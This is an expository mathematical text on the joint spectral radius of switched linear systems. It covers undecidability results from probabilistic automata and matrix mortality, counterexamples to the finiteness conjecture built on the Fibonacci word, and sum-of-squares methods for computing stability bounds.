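In the two-state example, P* is (0 0; 10/9 0). The product P⁴P* has eigenvalue 0.9375/0.9, or about 1.042. It uses five matrices, so ρ is at least the fifth root of this eigenvalue, about 1.008. Reading more letters before each restart gives a larger factor but spreads it over more steps. Six letters give the largest growth per step, ρ = 1.0129.

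The growth disappears if the automaton returns from state 2 to state 1 with probability 1/18 at each step, which makes its matrix (1/2 1/2; 1/18 17/18). The acceptance probability after t letters is then 0.9 · (1 − (4/9)ᵗ), which approaches 0.9 but never reaches it.

| Letters before restart | f(w), original | Growth per step, original | f(w), variant | Growth per step, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
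| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.745 | 0.5000 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.7500 | 0.941 | 0.7222 | 0.929 |
| 3 | 0.8750 | 0.993 | 0.8210 | 0.977 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 1.008 | 0.8649 | 0.992 |
| 6 | 0.9844 | 1.013 | 0.8931 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.9990 | 1.010 | 0.8997 | 0.99997 |

For the variant, ρ is exactly 1 and no product has a row-sum norm above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This follows from the formula for f(w). The table alone would not prove it, because an automaton that first exceeded 0.9 after a million letters could give the same six rows. With several letters, the number of words also grows exponentially with their length, and in general no formula covers them all.

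### From many matrices to two

An automaton with k letters gives k + 1 matrices. To reduce any set of m matrices of size n to a pair, Blondel and Tsitsiklis use a state vector with m compartments, each holding a vector of length n. The first matrix, A, multiplies the contents of each compartment i by the i-th original matrix. The second, T, shifts the contents of all the compartments cyclically by one place.

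To multiply one compartment's contents by a particular original matrix, we apply T at most m − 1 times to move them into the right place, then apply A. The other compartments' contents undergo different products, but these are also products of the original matrices. The products of A and T therefore stay bounded exactly when the original products do, and the pair has ρ above 1 exactly when the original set does. The value of ρ can change, because the rotations add steps but no growth.

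### Why no algorithm decides emptiness

The reduction relies on the undecidability of the emptiness problem. In 2000, Blondel and Tsitsiklis reported that they could find no complete published proof of it, only a few lines in a book by Azaria Paz that depend on a long chain of lemmas. Rote (2024) gives three complete proofs in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*. He traces the first to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969 and notes that the literature almost always credits it to Paz.

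That first proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Given a list of pairs of words, the problem asks whether some sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, gives the same text when we join the first words as when we join the second words. For the pairs (0, 01) and (10, 0), taking the first pair and then the second gives 010 both times.

A finite automaton cannot store texts of unlimited length in its states, but a probabilistic one can encode them in its probabilities. We can use the matrix P from the example for the digit 1 and (1 0; 1/2 1/2) for the digit 0. After this automaton reads a string of digits, its acceptance probability is the binary fraction with those digits in reverse order. Four 1s give 0.1111 in binary, or 0.9375, as found above.

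We can now build an automaton that has one letter for each pair of words and processes the digits of the first word of the pair. A second automaton does the same with the second words. Call their acceptance probabilities φ and ψ. Once the words are recoded so that none ends in a zero, a sequence of pairs solves Post's problem exactly when φ = ψ. To test for equality, a larger automaton chooses at random between three procedures:

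- with probability 1/2, it runs both automata and accepts if both accept;
- with probability 1/4, it runs two independent copies of the first and accepts unless both accept;
- with probability 1/4, it does the same with two copies of the second.

Its acceptance probability is

½φψ + ¼(1 − φ²) + ¼(1 − ψ²) = ½ − ¼(φ − ψ)²,

which equals 1/2 for a solution and is smaller for every other sequence. The emptiness problem requires a probability strictly above the threshold. The proof therefore mixes in one more state, whose contribution shrinks with the length of the word and is never larger than the shortfall of a wrong sequence. This lifts the solutions above the threshold, which is now 1/4, and nothing else. An algorithm for emptiness would thus solve Post's problem.

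Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found a quite different proof in 1989. Their automaton reads a supposed record of a computation and checks, with finite memory, whether counters of any size agree from one step to the next. To compare counts i and j, it flips one coin 2i times, another 2j times, and two further coins i + j times each. If i = j, each coin is equally likely to come up all heads. If i and j differ, the first two coins together have a better chance of producing an all-heads run than the other two, and a check on the remainder of i − j after division by 12 ensures that the advantage is at least 2¹¹ to 1. Such runs are very rare, so the automaton has to read the record many times.

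In this proof, either some word has an acceptance probability above 0.99 or every word has one below 0.01. Despite this gap, ρ can still be very close to 1, because the gain from a restart is spread over the whole length of the word. Rote estimates that a computation of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions. For ten steps this is about 10⁶¹, and ρ would exceed 1 by less than 10⁻⁵⁰.

### How small the matrices can be

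The theorem does not require very large matrices. Rote's 2024 paper collects and updates earlier bounds by Volker Claus and Mika Hirvensalo, and adds a case where the automaton is fixed and only its starting distribution varies. His later paper, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, lowers all these bounds.

| Version of the emptiness problem | 2024 paper | Later paper |
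|---|---|---|
| Few states, matrices part of the input | 5 matrices, 9×9 | 4 matrices, 7×7 |
| Few states, matrices fixed | 53 matrices, 11×11 | 6 matrices, 7×7 |
| Two matrices, part of the input | 20×20 | 18×18 |
| Two matrices, fixed | 572×572 | 28×28 |

Adding a restart matrix to the four 7×7 matrices gives a set of five, and no algorithm can decide whether ρ is at most 1 for all sets of this form. The rotation turns each set of five into a pair of 35×35 matrices. Adding a restart matrix to the fixed pair instead gives a set of three 28×28 matrices, in which only the restart matrix varies.

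Rote also extended the theorem on ρ to pairs of matrices whose entries are all strictly positive. The original construction does not cover this case because its restart matrix and rotation both contain zeros. Bui (2022) had assumed the positive case for a result in *Growth of Bilinear Maps III*. Positive matrices are irreducible, so their products stay bounded if ρ is 1. Undecidability therefore does not require a slow drift from one part of the state to another, or a part that the rest cannot influence.

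### Three questions about the number 1

The search through longer and longer products can confirm that ρ is above 1 by finding a product whose spectral radius exceeds 1, or that ρ is below 1 by reaching a length at which every product has norm below 1. The search eventually stops unless ρ is exactly 1.

It is undecidable whether ρ ≤ 1. A program can search for a product with spectral radius above 1, and it halts exactly when ρ > 1. No procedure can confirm every case in which ρ ≤ 1, because running it alongside this search would decide the question. Bui points out that the problem is also no harder than the halting problem, since a method for deciding whether programs halt could be applied to the search program.

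It also follows that no algorithm can compute from the matrices a positive lower bound on ρ − 1 that holds whenever ρ > 1. Algorithms can approximate ρ to any accuracy, so such a bound would let us decide whether ρ ≤ 1. For N×N matrices of nonnegative integers, there is such a bound, because ρ cannot lie between 1 and 2^(1/N²).

The theorem does not settle whether stability, the condition ρ < 1, is decidable. Every set in the construction contains a stochastic matrix, which has 1 as an eigenvalue, so ρ ≥ 1 and the system is not stable, whichever automaton is used. *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015) and Bui's 2022 paper still describe the decidability of stability as an open question.

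Some later papers misreport the theorem. *Undecidable problems associated with variational quantum algorithms* (2025) credits Blondel and Tsitsiklis with showing that the convergence of matrix products is undecidable, although it later restates the theorem correctly. The original abstract may have contributed to this, because it says that the "robust stability" of time-varying linear systems is undecidable, while the corresponding corollary is about whether all trajectories stay bounded. Blondel and Tsitsiklis prove the same for a simple system that switches according to the sign of a linear function of its state. *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* distinguishes the two conditions, giving ρ < 1 as the test for stability and ρ ≤ 1 as the undecidable problem.

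*On the Joint Spectral Radius for Bounded Matrix Languages* (Bell, Halava and Hirvensalo, 2010) considers systems in which the maximum number of switches is fixed in advance. An algorithm can then decide whether every trajectory converges to zero, because a single mode acts forever after the last switch, but there is still no algorithm that can decide whether every trajectory stays bounded.

### Choosing the sequence, or leaving it to chance

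So far we have assumed the worst switching sequence, but a designer who controls the sequence would rather know the best one. The lower spectral radius measures growth under the best switching. It is defined like ρ, but uses the smallest norm among the products of each length instead of the largest. If it is below 1, repeating some finite schedule of modes forever brings every starting state to zero.

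Random switching lies in between. Suppose each step draws a mode independently, with fixed probabilities. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average growth per step in the logarithm of the product's norm, and e raised to this exponent is a typical growth factor per step. Calculating such constants is an old problem, and John Kingman gave it "pride of place among the unsolved problems" of his branch of probability.

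For the running pair A = a · (1 1; 0 1) and B = a · (1 0; 1 1), the lower spectral radius is a, which a designer achieves by never switching. No sequence grows more slowly, because a product of k modes has determinant a²ᵏ and so has spectral radius at least aᵏ. Random switching with equal odds gives a growth factor of about 1.49a, and the worst sequence gives 1.618a. At a = 0.65 the three growth factors are 0.65, 0.97 and 1.05, so the system is unstable under arbitrary switching, but a random sequence sends the state to zero with probability 1. *Probabilistic Analysis of the Random Spectral Radius for a Matrix Family* (2025) notes that one set of matrices can have some sequences of products that vanish and others that are unbounded.

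An algorithm can approximate ρ to any accuracy, given enough time. But Tsitsiklis and Blondel (1997) proved that no algorithm can approximate the lower spectral radius or the growth factor under random switching, even roughly. For any absolute error K and any relative error L below 100%, no algorithm can estimate either quantity to within K plus L times its true value for every pair of integer matrices.

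The proof uses mortality. A set of matrices is mortal if some finite product of them is the zero matrix. For example, the projections (1 0; 0 0) and (0 0; 0 1) are a mortal pair because their product is zero. Michael Paterson showed in 1970, again starting from Post's correspondence problem, that no algorithm decides mortality for finite sets of 3×3 integer matrices. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1996), in *When is a pair of matrices mortal?*, extended this result to pairs, using the same rotation of compartments as in their later theorem. The matrices in the pair are 33×33 in the 1996 report and 48×48 in the 1997 paper.

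Given a set of integer matrices, Tsitsiklis and Blondel multiply each by a large number c and add one state coordinate, which every mode multiplies by a small number d. If the set is mortal, meaning some product of its matrices equals zero, that product sets the original coordinates to zero and leaves only the extra one, so the best growth factor is d. A random sequence eventually contains that product with probability 1, so its growth factor is also d. If the set is not mortal, every product of k of the original matrices has a nonzero integer entry. After scaling, that entry is at least cᵏ in absolute value, so both growth factors are at least c.

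We can make c and d as far apart as we like. Suppose an algorithm could estimate the true value with an error of at most 1,000 plus 90% of that value. With d = 1 and c = 20,020, its output would be at most 1,001.9 for a mortal set and at least 1,002 for any other, so it would decide mortality and therefore cannot exist.

The argument needs matrices with negative entries. If all the entries are nonnegative, mortality depends only on which of them are zero, so an algorithm can decide it by going through the finitely many patterns of zeros. Tsitsiklis and Blondel prove only that this case is NP-hard. But whether ρ ≤ 1 remains undecidable even for positive matrices.

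No general design tool can therefore take a set of modes and either return a stabilising schedule or correctly report that none exists. Tsitsiklis and Blondel state as a corollary that it is undecidable whether some product of two given matrices is stable. A search that computes the spectral radius of each product in turn will find a stabilising schedule if one exists. But if it has found none after a billion products, a later product may still be stable. *On feedback stabilization of linear switched systems via switching signal control* (2016) lists the existence of a stabilising schedule among the simplest questions about switched systems that turn out to be extremely challenging.

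These results concern a single sequence that works for every starting state. Choosing modes according to the current state can succeed even when no such sequence exists. For example, suppose one mode halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, and the other rotates the state by 10 degrees. Every product has determinant 1, so no sequence brings all starting states to zero. But any state can be rotated until it lies within 5 degrees of the horizontal axis, where applying the first mode leaves at most 53% of its length. Repeating this sends the state to zero. *Stabilizability and lower spectral radius for linear switched systems with singular matrices* (2025) compares the lower spectral radius with the growth factor achievable when the sequence may depend on the starting state, and shows that the two are equal if every matrix has rank one.

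## A pair of matrices whose worst switching sequence never repeats

With equal weights, the running pair grows fastest when its two modes alternate, so repeating one short product reaches ρ exactly. A set of matrices has the finiteness property if, for some k, a product of k of its matrices has spectral radius ρᵏ. Jeffrey Lagarias and Yang Wang conjectured in 1995 that every finite set of real matrices has this property. Gurvits independently posed an equivalent conjecture, which he attributed to E. S. Pyatnitskii.

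If the conjecture were true, an algorithm could decide whether ρ is below 1. Blondel and Tsitsiklis give the argument and credit it to Lagarias and Wang. The algorithm is the search through longer and longer products, except that it answers "not stable" as soon as some product has spectral radius at least 1, rather than only when one is above 1.

The algorithm would always stop. If ρ < 1, it stops as before, at a length where every product has norm below 1. If ρ ≥ 1, the finiteness property guarantees a product of some length k with spectral radius ρᵏ, which is at least 1. For matrices with rational entries, Alfred Tarski's procedure can decide in finitely many steps whether a spectral radius is at least 1, because this is a question about the roots of a polynomial.

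The algorithm can run forever only if ρ = 1 and every finite product has spectral radius below 1. According to the conjecture, no set of matrices meets both conditions. The conjecture was compatible with the undecidability of ρ ≤ 1, because the algorithm stops when it finds a product with spectral radius exactly 1, and this doesn't settle whether ρ ≤ 1, since some longer product may have spectral radius above 1.

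### How the weight on B changes the worst sequence

The running pair, with a suitable weight on B, is a counterexample to the conjecture. We take a = 1, which gives A = (1 1; 0 1) and B = (1 0; 1 1), and multiply B by a weight c between 0 and 1. If a sequence uses B in a share γ of its steps, the weight multiplies its growth per step by c^γ. When c is 1, the worst sequence uses B half the time. When c is 0, any use of B makes the product zero, so the worst sequence uses only A. For values of c in between, a larger share of B (up to one half) makes the unweighted product grow faster but also adds factors of c.

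For a given share of Bs, the order also matters. AABB and ABAB each contain two Bs, but AABB has trace 6 and ABAB has trace 7. Both products have determinant 1, so ABAB also has the larger spectral radius, 6.85 against 5.83. Reversing the middle two letters of AABB gives ABAB. Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov use reversals of this kind to compare products in *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*. Hare and colleagues show that whenever the Bs are unevenly spread, some reversal increases the spectral radius. In the worst sequences, the numbers of Bs in any two stretches of equal length therefore differ by at most one. For a share of 2/5, the worst sequence repeats AABAB.

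A short calculation shows when alternation stops being the worst sequence. Insert one extra A into a long alternating product, giving (AB)ⁿA. Its trace is twice a Fibonacci number, so its spectral radius is about 2/√5, or 0.894, times what growth at 1.618 per step would give. The extra A carries no factor of c, while the alternating sequence averages a factor of √c per step, so the insertion multiplies the growth by 0.894/√c compared with an alternating sequence of the same length. This factor is above 1 exactly when c is below 4/5, which agrees with a result from Jacques Theys's doctoral thesis, cited by Hare and colleagues, that alternation remains the worst sequence for every weight from 4/5 to 1. The same calculation for two other patterns gives the following ranges.

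| Weight c | Repeated pattern | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | AB | 1/2 |
| 0.7494 to 0.7897 | AABAB | 2/5 |
| 0.5734 to 0.7445 | AAB | 1/3 |

Patterns with intermediate shares have their own ranges of the weight in the gaps. Hare and colleagues conjecture that the graph of the share against the weight is a "devil's staircase", which has a flat step at every rational share but rises without jumps.

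### The weights between the steps

Hare and colleagues prove that at each weight c, all sequences that grow at the rate ρ have the same long-run share of B. They also prove that as c rises from 0 to 1, this share changes continuously from 0 to 1/2 and never decreases. It therefore takes every value in between, including the irrational ones. A periodic sequence that uses B in j of every k steps has the rational share j/k. At a weight where the share is irrational, no periodic sequence can grow at the rate ρ, so the finiteness property fails.

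Thierry Bousch and Jean Mairesse first refuted the conjecture in 2002, using iterated function systems and other tools from dynamics. Blondel and colleagues then found a more elementary proof, published in full in 2003. They show that, for each finite pattern, the weights at which repeating that pattern is worst form a closed interval. The intervals of two patterns are disjoint unless the patterns produce the same periodic sequence up to its starting point. There are only countably many finite patterns, and countably many disjoint closed intervals cannot fill the range from 0 to 1 unless one of them does so alone. This leaves uncountably many weights, each of which gives a counterexample. Victor Kozyakin gave a third proof in 2005.

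All three proofs show that a family of pairs must contain a counterexample, without identifying one. Hare and colleagues found the first explicit weight,

c = 0.749326546330…,

at which the share of B is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. One worst sequence at this weight is the Fibonacci word. It is built by starting with B and A, then forming each new word by writing the last word followed by the one before it: AB, ABA, ABAAB, ABAABABA and so on.

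To find the weight, Hare and colleagues look at how the best unweighted growth depends on the share of B. At the right weight, a slightly larger share raises the logarithm of this growth by exactly as much as the extra factors of c lower it. So −log c is the slope of that logarithm at 0.382. They compute the slope from the traces of the Fibonacci products, which run 2, 2, 3, 4, 10, 37, 366, 13,532. From the fifth on, each trace is the product of the previous two minus the one before those. Successive approximations to c include

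37⁵/10⁸ ≈ 0.693, 37¹³/366⁸ ≈ 0.756 and 13,532¹³/366²¹ ≈ 0.7492.

Six steps later the error is below 10⁻⁶². Despite this speed, Hare and colleagues could not prove that the limit is irrational.

### What a test of periodic patterns can miss

At this weight ρ is about 1.4092. Dividing both matrices by ρ gives a pair whose joint spectral radius is 1, so the switched system is not stable. Yet every periodic switching sequence sends the state to zero, because its average growth factor per step is strictly below 1. Under the Fibonacci word, the length of a state that starts at (1, 1) never falls below some fixed positive number.

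The best periodic patterns converge so slowly that a simulation could hardly detect it.

| Repeated pattern | Share of B | Steps for the state to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.500 | 113 |
| AAB | 0.333 | about 2,600 |
| AABAB | 0.400 | about 460,000 |
| AABAABAB | 0.375 | about 1 billion |
| next Fibonacci pattern, 13 steps | 0.385 | about 2 · 10¹⁴ |

Even a test of every periodic pattern would therefore pass an unstable system. This can happen only when ρ is exactly 1. By Berger and Wang's theorem, some periodic patterns have growth rates arbitrarily close to ρ, so if ρ is above 1, some periodic pattern diverges.

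A real test covers only finitely many patterns, so it can also miss systems with ρ above 1. If we scale the same pair so that ρ = 1.0001, testing every pattern of up to four steps would show only convergence, because the first pattern to diverge is AABAB.

Exact counterexamples seem to be rare. In *Spectrum Maximizing Products are not generically unique*, Bochi and Laskawiec (2023) report Mohsen Maesumi's conjecture that almost every finite set of matrices has a worst finite product, meaning that the exceptions have volume zero. Experiments support it. A worst product need not be unique, even if cyclic rearrangements are counted as the same product. Bochi and Laskawiec construct a pair of 2×2 matrices for which AABABB and BBABAA are both worst, and both remain worst after any small enough change to the entries.

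In *Joint spectral radius and forbidden products* (2024), Vladimirov still lists Maesumi's question among the main open problems about ρ. He generated a billion random pairs of 2×2 matrices with normally distributed entries and compared the growth rates of all patterns of up to eight steps. For about 762 million pairs, repeating one matrix gave the fastest growth, and for another 131 million, alternating the two did. This test cannot detect longer patterns that grow faster. Also, the closed-loop matrices of two controllers for one plant are not independent random draws.

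### Matrices with rational entries

An algorithm can read only matrices with a finite description, and the undecidability theorems concern matrices with rational entries. The known counterexamples do not show whether every finite set of rational matrices has the finiteness property. Hare and colleagues ask whether an irrational share always requires an irrational weight. If it does, their family contains no rational counterexample.

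Multiplying every matrix by a common denominator makes all the entries whole numbers and does not change which product is worst. Jungers and Blondel simplified the problem further in *On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices* (2008), proving that all sets of nonnegative rational matrices have the finiteness property if and only if all pairs of 0–1 matrices do. If negative entries are allowed, the same equivalence holds with pairs whose entries are 0, 1 or −1.

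Blondel, Jungers and Vladimir Protasov conjectured that the finiteness property holds for every pair of matrices with entries 0 and 1, and for every pair with entries 0, 1 and −1. *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* explains that stability would be decidable for all nonnegative rational matrices if the first conjecture were true, and for all rational matrices if the second were.

Part of the motivation for the conjectures is that 0–1 matrices describe graphs. Jungers and Blondel found it natural to expect that some periodic route through a pair of graphs would be best, and there seemed to be one in every case computed by then. The conjectures have been proved for 2×2 matrices, both with entries 0 and 1, where the worst products are always very short, and with entries 0, 1 and −1. But the conjectures cover matrices of every size, and there are only 120 pairs of different 2×2 matrices of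 the first kind and 3,240 of the second.

### No computable bound on the length

Even if every set of rational matrices had a worst finite product, no algorithm could compute how far to search for it. Blondel and Tsitsiklis considered a stronger version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm computes from the matrices a length t at which some product reaches ρ. We could then form all products of length t and check whether any has spectral radius above 1. This would decide whether ρ ≤ 1, which no algorithm can do. The same argument rules out any computable upper bound on t, since we could check every length up to the bound.

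The matrices built from probabilistic automata illustrate the difference, because they all have the finiteness property. We can cyclically rearrange any product that includes restarts into blocks, each made of a word w followed by a restart. Each block multiplies the volume of fluid by f(w)/λ. No mixture of blocks grows faster per step than repeating the best block in it.

The factor f(w)/λ is at most 1/λ, and the growth per step is smaller when a block spreads that factor over more steps, so for any given rate above 1, only finitely many blocks can grow faster. So if some block grows at a rate above 1, there is a fastest block, and repeating it achieves ρ. Otherwise ρ = 1, and repeating any single letter matrix achieves it, since each has 1 as an eigenvalue. But no algorithm can compute a bound on the length of the fastest block for every automaton, because such an algorithm would solve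 the emptiness problem.

### Pairs with a rank-one matrix

The restart matrix has rank one, so it sends every state onto a single line. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2011) proved in *The finite-step realizability of the joint spectral radius* that any pair of real matrices has the finiteness property if one of them has rank one. If the entries are rational, the algorithm based on the conjecture therefore always stops on such a pair, and stability is decidable.

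For example, take A as above and replace B with C = (0 0; 1 0), which copies the first coordinate into the second and sets the first to zero. Starting from (0, 1), applying A ℓ times gives (ℓ, 1), and applying C then gives (0, ℓ). These ℓ + 1 steps multiply the state by ℓ, so the growth per step is the (ℓ + 1)-th root of ℓ. For ℓ from 1 to 5, this is 1, 1.260, 1.316, 1.320 and 1.308, and it keeps falling for larger ℓ. So the worst sequence repeats AAAAC, and ρ is the fifth root of 4.

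The same argument works for any pair with a rank-one matrix. After each use of that matrix, the state lies on the same line, so a single number describes it. Each block, from one use to the next, multiplies that number by a fixed factor, so mixing blocks cannot produce faster growth than repeating the best one. If no block is best, because ever longer blocks do slightly better, then their growth rates approach at most that of the other matrix alone, and repeating the other matrix reaches ρ. Dai and colleagues give a different proof, based on Barabanov's norm, and a formula for ρ that uses only products in which one matrix acts several times and then the other does.

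A plant's closed-loop matrix can have rank one if a controller resets all but one of the state coordinates, or sets every coordinate in fixed proportion to a single measured quantity. The theorem covers switching between such a controller and one other linear controller.

### Whether stability is decidable

Whether ρ < 1 is decidable for rational matrices in general appears to be still an open question, as it was when Bui wrote in 2022. *A Poincaré-Bendixson theorem for Bebutov shifts and applications to switched systems* (Bochi and Morris, 2026) reviews the finiteness conjecture and its counterexamples without mentioning an answer to this question, although decidability is not its subject.

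A proof that stability is undecidable would also refute the conjectures about rational matrices. The algorithm based on the finiteness property would run forever on some rational set, so by the theorem of Jungers and Blondel there would be a pair with entries 0, 1 and −1 whose worst sequence never repeats. The converse does not follow, because a rational counterexample would rule out only this algorithm, and another algorithm might still decide stability.

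### Periodic switching in continuous time

The continuous-time version of the finiteness question now has a complete answer. Let dx/dt = A x, where A switches among finitely many matrices and their weighted averages. Suppose that the state tends to zero under every constant or periodic switching law. Bochi and Morris prove that if the state has at most three coordinates, it then tends to zero exponentially under every switching law. Morris recently showed that this can fail for four or more coordinates.

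The proof considers a system at the boundary of stability and uses a norm of Barabanov's type, in which at least one trajectory from every point has constant norm. With two coordinates, such a trajectory moves along a closed curve. It either goes all the way round and can repeat forever, or settles at a point where some average of the modes holds the state still. In both cases, some periodic or constant switching law does not send the state to zero.

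With three coordinates, the trajectory moves on a surface shaped like a sphere. For smooth flows, the classical Poincaré–Bendixson theorem guarantees that a trajectory on a sphere approaches a rest point or a cycle. Bochi and Morris extend the theorem to trajectories that can switch. Whenever a trajectory returns to a point, repeating the switching used between the two visits gives a periodic trajectory that does not decay.

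The four-coordinate counterexample combines two copies of a two-coordinate system at the boundary of stability, with one copy running √2 times as fast. Each copy decays unless the switching is synchronized with its cycle. Because √2 is irrational, no periodic law can be synchronized with both, so under any periodic law at least one copy decays while the other stays bounded. The coordinates of the combined system are products of one coordinate from each copy, so they tend to zero. Under a law synchronized with both copies, which never repeats, the combined state does not tend to zero.

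Two coordinates are enough for a counterexample in discrete time, as the weighted running pair shows. The state jumps from point to point, so it can move around a closed curve forever without landing on the same point twice.

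## A stable pair that simple tests reject: computing bounds in practice

Despite the hardness results, it is often possible to compute ρ to several digits for one given set of matrices. Most methods do this by searching for a certificate, meaning a norm or a Lyapunov function that anyone can check and that proves an upper bound on ρ. A Lyapunov function is a positive function of the state that decreases at every step. Much depends on which functions a method considers, as this pair shows:

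C₁ = (1 0; 1 0) and C₂ = (0 1; 0 −1).

C₁ takes the state (x, y) to (x, x), and C₂ takes it to (y, −y). Any product of the two sets both coordinates to the same starting coordinate, up to sign, so its entries are all 0, 1 or −1. Products therefore stay bounded, and since C₁ leaves (1, 1) unchanged, ρ = 1. Multiplying both matrices by 0.8 gives a stable system with ρ = 0.8, but the test that control engineers usually try first fails to prove it stable.

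### Why one ellipse is not enough

That test looks for a quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues. The level sets of V are ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions, and the square root of V is a norm. The quadratic bound is the smallest γ ≥ 0 (strictly, the infimum) for which some P satisfies V(Mx) ≤ γ²V(x) for every mode M and every state x. If the bound is below 1, the system is stable, because a single V shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, whichever mode is active.

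For a fixed γ, the matrix γ²P − MᵀPM must have no negative eigenvalue for any mode M. This matrix depends linearly on the entries of P, so the suitable choices of P form a convex set. Finding such a P is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle to any accuracy in polynomial time. The algorithm searches for γ by bisection, lowering it if the solver finds a P and raising it if not.

For C₁ and C₂, the quadratic bound is √2. The ordinary Euclidean norm gives this value, and the parallelogram law shows that no ellipse gives a smaller one. For any quadratic V,

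V(1, 1) + V(1, −1) = 2V(1, 0) + 2V(0, 1).

C₁ takes (1, 0) to (1, 1), and C₂ takes (0, 1) to (1, −1). Whichever ellipse we choose, the sum of V at the two outputs is twice its sum at the two inputs, so at least one of the steps multiplies V by 2 or more. Scaling the matrices by 0.8 scales the output values of V by 0.64, so that step still multiplies V by at least 1.28.

Parrilo and Jadbabaie (2007), in *Approximation of the joint spectral radius using sum of squares*, based this example on a construction by Tsuyoshi Ando and Mau-Hsiang Shih. It is the worst case in two dimensions, because the quadratic bound is at most √n times ρ for n×n matrices. The proof uses Fritz John's theorem that every convex body symmetric about the origin lies between some ellipsoid and a copy of it enlarged √n times. By Rota and Strang's theorem, there is a norm in which no mode stretches a vector by much more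 than a factor of ρ. Replacing the unit ball of that norm with John's ellipsoid raises the bound by at most a factor of √n.

The quadratic bound is also at most √m times ρ, where m is the number of modes. For two controllers, it is therefore at most 41% too high, however many state coordinates the plant has, and a single ellipsoid is enough to prove stability if ρ is below 0.707.

We can tighten the bound by applying the same test to all products of t modes and taking the t-th root. For C₁ and C₂ this gives 2^(1/(2t)), as Ahmadi, Jungers and colleagues (2011) report in *Joint Spectral Radius and Path-Complete Graph Lyapunov Functions*. Products of length 2 give 1.189, which proves the scaled pair stable, since 0.8 · 1.189 is about 0.95. But no finite length gives exactly 1, and coming within 1% requires products of length 35, of which there are 34 billion.

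### Polynomials of higher degree

A different function, V(x, y) = x⁴ + y⁴, proves that the scaled pair is stable. After one step, both coordinates have absolute value 0.8|x| or both have absolute value 0.8|y|. The new value of V is therefore 2 · 0.8⁴ = 0.8192 times either x⁴ or y⁴, which is at most 0.8192 times the old value.

For the unscaled pair this function gives only ρ ≤ 2^(1/4), or 1.189. Parrilo and Jadbabaie use a better polynomial of the same degree,

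V(x, y) = (x² − y²)² + ε(x² + y²)²,

where ε is a small positive number. Both modes send every state to a diagonal, where the first term is zero. After C₁, V equals 4εx⁴, and

(1 + ε)V(x, y) − 4εx⁴ = (x² − y² − ε(x² + y²))².

The right-hand side is a square, so C₁ never multiplies V by more than 1 + ε. A similar identity gives the same bound for C₂. Since V has degree 4, ρ is at most the fourth root of 1 + ε, and we can make ε as small as we like. The best bound from polynomials of degree 4 is therefore exactly 1. With ε = 0.01, the level sets of V are four-pointed stars that reach about three times as far along the diagonals as along the axes. No norm has a unit ball of this shape, because unit balls are convex.

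In general, the method looks for a positive polynomial V, with all terms of the same even degree 2d, such that V(Mx) ≤ γ^(2d) · V(x) for every mode. Even at degree 4, checking whether a polynomial is positive everywhere is NP-hard, as Ahmadi and Jungers (2015), in *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*, point out. Parrilo and Jadbabaie therefore require V and each difference γ^(2d) · V(x) − V(Mx) to be sums of squares of other polynomials. For example,

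2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)²,

so this polynomial is never negative, although two of its terms can be. A polynomial of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀQz, where z lists all the monomials of degree d and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding Q is again a semidefinite program, and at degree 2 the method is the ellipsoid test.

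If the solver finds no suitable polynomial at γ = 1, the system may still be stable. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) describes how the dual of the semidefinite program can then help generate unstable trajectories.

### How close the polynomials come

The sum-of-squares bound of degree 2d is at least ρ and at most η^(1/(2d)) · ρ, where η is the number of modes m or the number of monomials of degree d in n variables, whichever is smaller.

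The proof of the bound that depends on the number of modes, m, resembles Berger and Wang's construction of a norm, but uses a sum where they took a maximum. Let |x| be the ordinary length of x, and define V(x) as the sum of |Px|^(2d)/βᵏ over every finite product P of modes, where k is the number of modes in P. There are mᵏ products of length k, and each contributes roughly (ρ^(2d)/β)ᵏ at most, so the sum is finite whenever β exceeds mρ^(2d). For any mode M, every term of V(Mx)/β also occurs in V(x), as the term for the product PM. The remaining terms of V(x) are sums of squares, so βV(x) − V(Mx) is too, and therefore V(Mx) ≤ βV(x). Choosing β just above mρ^(2d) gives a bound just above m^(1/(2d)) · ρ.

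To derive the second factor, which depends on the number of monomials, Parrilo and Jadbabaie replace the state with a list of its scaled degree-d monomials. For a state (u, v) and d = 2, the list is (u², √2·uv, v²), and its Euclidean length is the square of the state's. Each mode acts on this list as a larger matrix, and the joint spectral radius of the larger matrices is ρᵈ. An ellipsoid in the larger space is defined by a polynomial of degree 2d in the original state, so John's theorem gives the factor.

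The first proof also leads to a bound that takes less computation and needs no semidefinite program. The smallest usable β is the spectral radius of the sum of the matrices that describe how each mode acts on the monomials of degree 2d. Protasov, and independently Blondel and Nesterov, had found equivalent bounds. Blondel and Nesterov's algorithm for fixed accuracy uses Kronecker powers, which repeat the same monomial many times. For 10×10 matrices at degree 16, those powers have 10¹⁶ rows, and removing the repetitions leaves about 2 million. The sum-of-squares bound is never worse than this spectral-radius bound and is often better.

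### Polynomial time with a large exponent

For two modes, the guaranteed factor is 2^(1/(2d)) in every dimension, so we can choose an accuracy, find the degree d that guarantees it, and keep d fixed as the matrices grow. The number of monomials of degree d is then polynomial in n, and so is the running time, which Parrilo and Jadbabaie estimate as proportional to n^(6d). The table shows the number of these monomials, which is also the number of rows in the matrix Q.

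| Guaranteed error for two modes | Degree 2d | Monomials, n = 4 | Monomials, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 19% | 4 | 10 | 55 |
| 9.1% | 8 | 35 | 715 |
| 4.4% | 16 | 165 | 24,310 |
| 1.0% | 70 | 8,436 | 709 million |
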